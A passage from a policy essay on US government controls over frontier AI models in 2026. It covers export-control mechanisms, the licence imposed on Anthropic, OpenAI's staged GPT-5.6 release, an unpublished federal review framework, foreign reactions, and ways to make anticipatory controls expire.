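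The Bureau also has a quick public procedure. Since 2012 it has been able to place an item that no existing entry covers in a holding category called 0Y521, where the Y stands for a letter showing whether the item is equipment, material, software or technology. The Commerce Department must find, with the agreement of the Defense and State departments, that the item gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that there are foreign policy reasons for control. Exporters then need a licence for every destination except Canada.

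A 0Y521 control lasts one year. The Bureau can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the United States has proposed the item to the relevant international group. After that, the Bureau can extend it only if its head finds that doing so serves national security or foreign policy. If the Bureau does nothing, the item returns to the residual category for unlisted goods, most of which need no licence. The Bureau used this procedure for the satellite-image software it restricted in January 2020, and extended the control when the first year ran out.

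The holding category suits an anticipatory control fairly well. It lets officials act before they finish their analysis and puts the burden on them to renew the control. The letter to Anthropic was just as quick, but it applied to one company and had no known end date.

Despite the name, an interim final rule can last for years. The Bureau puts it into effect before taking comments, and it stays in force until somebody changes it. The 2022 chip rule was an interim final rule. The Bureau has amended it several times, but its central restrictions are still in place four years later.

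### From voluntary review to staged release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Under his order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

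Under one clause of the order, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only prevents agencies from treating the order as a source of licensing power, and another clause preserves the powers they already have. An administration official later overstated the first clause by describing it as a bar on mandatory licensing. Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement on two new models, but it was consistent with the text of the order because he relied on export control law.

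The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part. It suggested that Congress consider the restrictions on Anthropic alongside the order, including how those restrictions affected industry compliance.

On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had pre-emptively asked an American company to restrict a model's launch. The preview began the next day with about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI used milder language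 in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, writing that it was limiting the preview at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI planned a general release for 9 July, after technical testing and talks with officials (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). A White House official denied approving anything, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 8 July 2026).

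It is hard to tell how much the letter to Anthropic influenced OpenAI, which had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month and might have agreed to a staged release anyway. But OpenAI agreed while Fable 5 was still off the market, so it could see what might happen if it refused. An administrative practice can become routine this way without a second letter, because companies comply with a request when they know an order is possible.

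CNBC later reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners for their most capable cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* also reports that officials denied this, saying that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

#### An unpublished framework

The administration finished its review framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies attended a 4 August meeting on the draft. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers complained about the secrecy.

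People briefed on the meetings described the framework to Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026). It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. The framework excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release.

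The performance threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". The framework is not classified, but an official told The Next Web that this did not oblige the administration to broadcast it. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that most open-source developers had not seen it either. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

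#### Export controls as a means of discipline

The plainest official account of how the June order might serve as a precedent came on 19 October from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were. He cited past limits on encryption exports and on foreigners' use of a technology.

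Michael also cited the Anthropic case as proof that the government would act. He said the company had refused to pull back a model after someone defeated its safeguards, and that the government imposed export controls within two hours. Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., so the refusal would have come in mid-afternoon.

His remark changes what the June order is a precedent for. Lutnick's letter gave the risk of foreign military use as the reason for the control. In Michael's account, the company's refusal to cooperate was at least as important. Officials could use a control based on refusal to cooperate against any developer, regardless of how its models compared with those sold abroad, and the accuracy of a forecast would hardly matter. But Michael's remark in an interview does not set policy, and he does not run the Bureau of Industry and Security.

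Congress could replace these informal arrangements. The Congressional Research Service mentions a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would create frameworks for transparency and assessment, as well as for security testing of frontier models. Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment. The only major published control since June is the November rule on rented chips, which does not restrict access to models.

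### Reactions abroad

Foreign governments noticed that the June letter made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. "Tech sovereignty" was a prominent theme at that month's G7 summit, although Axios' *AI+ Government* observed that the leaders also knew they could not rely only on domestic models.

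Foreign developers used the order in their marketing. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites the Chinese company Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and promised customers access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these responses to the order, but training a leading model takes more than a day or two. The companies must have developed their products earlier and then adjusted their marketing.

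The same caution applies to figures on the use of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models' share of usage rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth probably came before June, and low prices could explain a lot of it. A better measure of the order's effect would be how often governments and large companies cite the risk of losing access when they choose a supplier.

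Woodward and Rogoyski make the fullest case for national AI capacity. They argue that access to leading models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, because defenders without such models will face attackers who have them. Relying on access that another government can withdraw within days is therefore a security risk. They draw on research by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how a country at the centre of an economic network can cut others off from it. Each use of that power gives other countries more reason to leave the network.

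Most countries cannot build an equivalent model. The Surrey academics Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. At that rate, it would rise between 32-fold and more than 500-fold over five years. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run such models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore distinguish training a model from inference, which means running a finished one. A medium-sized country can own the computers for inference, use open-weight models on them and share larger projects with its neighbours.

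They acknowledge a weakness in this plan, which is that the best open-weight models are Chinese and China could restrict the next generation. Its October draft on model weights makes that more likely. In July, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China was already moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. The American order may have encouraged this, but China has required security assessments of public AI services since 2023, so its officials did not need an American example.

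In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, who is president of the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, expects some countries to accept a weaker model in return for secure access. He warns that this would undermine the US goal of getting its allies to build on American technology.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

People who defend early action rely on the argument that spread can't be reversed. They can add that a mistaken restriction on a closed model may mean only a few weeks of lost business, about as long as the June controls lasted.

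The newest form of the argument concerns AI that builds its own successors. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic and others who favour strict controls believe the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in computing power before such AI arrives. They also believe it can risk slowing its own development only if controls slow China too. Opponents such as Jensen Huang regard self-improving AI as another step in AI's normal development and expect stricter controls to speed up Chinese self-reliance.

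Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms could use by 2030 if the chip controls were strictly enforced.

| US policy | Chinese chip output grows well | Chinese chip output grows poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional, with access through US cloud companies | 3 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement | 5 | 17 |

If effective computation grows fourfold a year for both sides, strict enforcement would add about four months to China's delay in the first case and eleven months in the second. China's own chip production matters as much in these estimates as the choice of US policy, and American officials can't control it directly. The value of acting early therefore depends partly on how many chips China is expected to produce.

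On the other side, James Lewis argues in an article for CEPA that effective controls rest on experience and evidence. Governments have seen what missiles and chemical weapons do, he writes, but have no comparable examples for AI. He also thinks the United States habitually overestimates how unique its technology is. He overstates the lack of evidence, since Anthropic had disclosed an espionage campaign that used its programming tool in 2025. But that campaign used an older model, so it did not show what Mythos 5 would add.

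A more serious objection is that if nearly every new frontier model meets the standard for control, officials must have some other reason for restricting one model and leaving another on sale. Outsiders cannot tell whether that reason is a secret test result or a quarrel with the company. In June the Commerce Department sent a letter to only one developer, although according to Anthropic's tests, other companies' models could do what Amazon had reported.

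The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that a temporary restriction on Mythos may have been right because the model was the first of its kind, but warns that it set dangerous precedents for controlling who can use AI. The think tank favours putting more effort into defences, since open models may match Mythos within a year. It notes that the administration had proposed cutting the federal cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million for 2027. This complicates the case for using controls to gain time, because defenders need money and staff to use that time well.

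David Sacks, the President's former adviser on AI, objected for a different reason. He warned in June that restricting access to American models would abandon the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The review framework also fits poorly with the argument from irreversible spread. It covers closed models, which a company can withdraw within hours, but leaves out open ones, which nobody can recall. The legal obstacles that Thorlin describes and the administration's support for open models may partly explain this choice. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help with open models if officials apply them at the right points in the supply chain. Controls on the weights themselves have to apply before publication.

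### Free-speech safeguards for licensing weights

Requiring a licence to publish model weights would raise a constitutional question that chip controls do not, because the First Amendment restricts the government's power to require permission for speech. It is unsettled whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) proposes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not they do.

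Existing law suggests what such protections might look like. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing board to decide within a short, fixed period. The board, not the film's distributor, had to go to court to justify a ban, and the court had to rule promptly. The judges in the 1999 encryption case found that the export rules lacked such safeguards.

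For model weights, the Bureau would have to give a developer an answer by a deadline and then persuade a judge to stop publication. This would lead to court rulings, which are usually absent from export controls, and make it harder to defend a purely political choice of target. But a judge would have to assess classified evidence about a new technology in a few weeks, and no appeal could undo a wrong decision to allow publication. The safeguards would also have done little for Anthropic in June, because it was selling access to its models and had no plan to publish their weights.

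### Devices that keep a forecast honest

An early control is easier to justify if it ends when the forecast proves wrong. Governments have tried several ways to make that happen.

| Device | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Temporary limits on new kinds of satellite imaging, 2020 | Officials eased the limits in 2023, about when the normal three-year maximum ran out |
| Published criteria | Size and error thresholds for quantum computers, 2024 | Companies can check whether a machine needs a licence, but not why the scale starts where it does |
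| Scheduled review | A commitment in 1999 to review computer thresholds every six months | Officials raised the threshold three times in the next 18 months |
| Automatic relaxation | The AI Diffusion Rule's provision for raising its threshold as open models grew, 2025 | The government rescinded the rule before anyone had to comply |
| Independent measurement | British and American tests of Kimi K3, 2026 | The institutes published results a week after release, but no control depended on them |

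An expiry date works only if officials have no other way to extend the control. Congress let the previous export control statute lapse in 2001, and presidents kept the regulations in force for 17 years by declaring a national emergency and renewing it annually. The length of the control also has to suit the technology. A one-year control on Mythos 5 would have stayed in force for about six months after Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly caught up with it. With a lag of four to seven months, officials would need to renew a model control every few months and show each time that the gap still existed.

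Published criteria make it harder for officials to single out a company. They also let companies design products that fall just below the threshold, and attackers might learn from a published cyber test which abilities officials fear. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing the kind of task, the required success rate and the reason for both, while keeping the test questions secret. The White House has kept both the test and the threshold classified, so a developer outside the framework cannot tell whether its next model would be covered.

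With scheduled reviews, the computer threshold changed more often, but the reasoning did not improve, as the mistaken 2002 forecast about Itanium servers showed. When the officials who set the threshold also review it, outsiders have little protection unless someone can reject a poor answer.

Automatic relaxation removes the need for a new decision, but someone still has to measure the trigger. Under the Diffusion Rule, officials would have needed a reliable figure for the computation used to train open models, which developers might not disclose. An official who wanted to keep the control could dispute the figure. A safer design would make the control lapse on a fixed date unless the government showed that the best open model was still below the threshold.

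Governments can now measure AI models better than they could measure earlier technologies. In May 2026 the U.S. government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the American testing centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, which also issues the export controls. Britain's AI Security Institute is independent of that department, but not of the British government, which is a U.S. ally.

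MacCarthy suggests going further, with a neutral technical body that sets standards for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model against those standards, including Chinese open-weight ones, and websites that host models would have to refuse any foreign open model without a certificate. People could still get copies from hosts outside US jurisdiction, so certification would be better for checking official claims than for stopping models from spreading.
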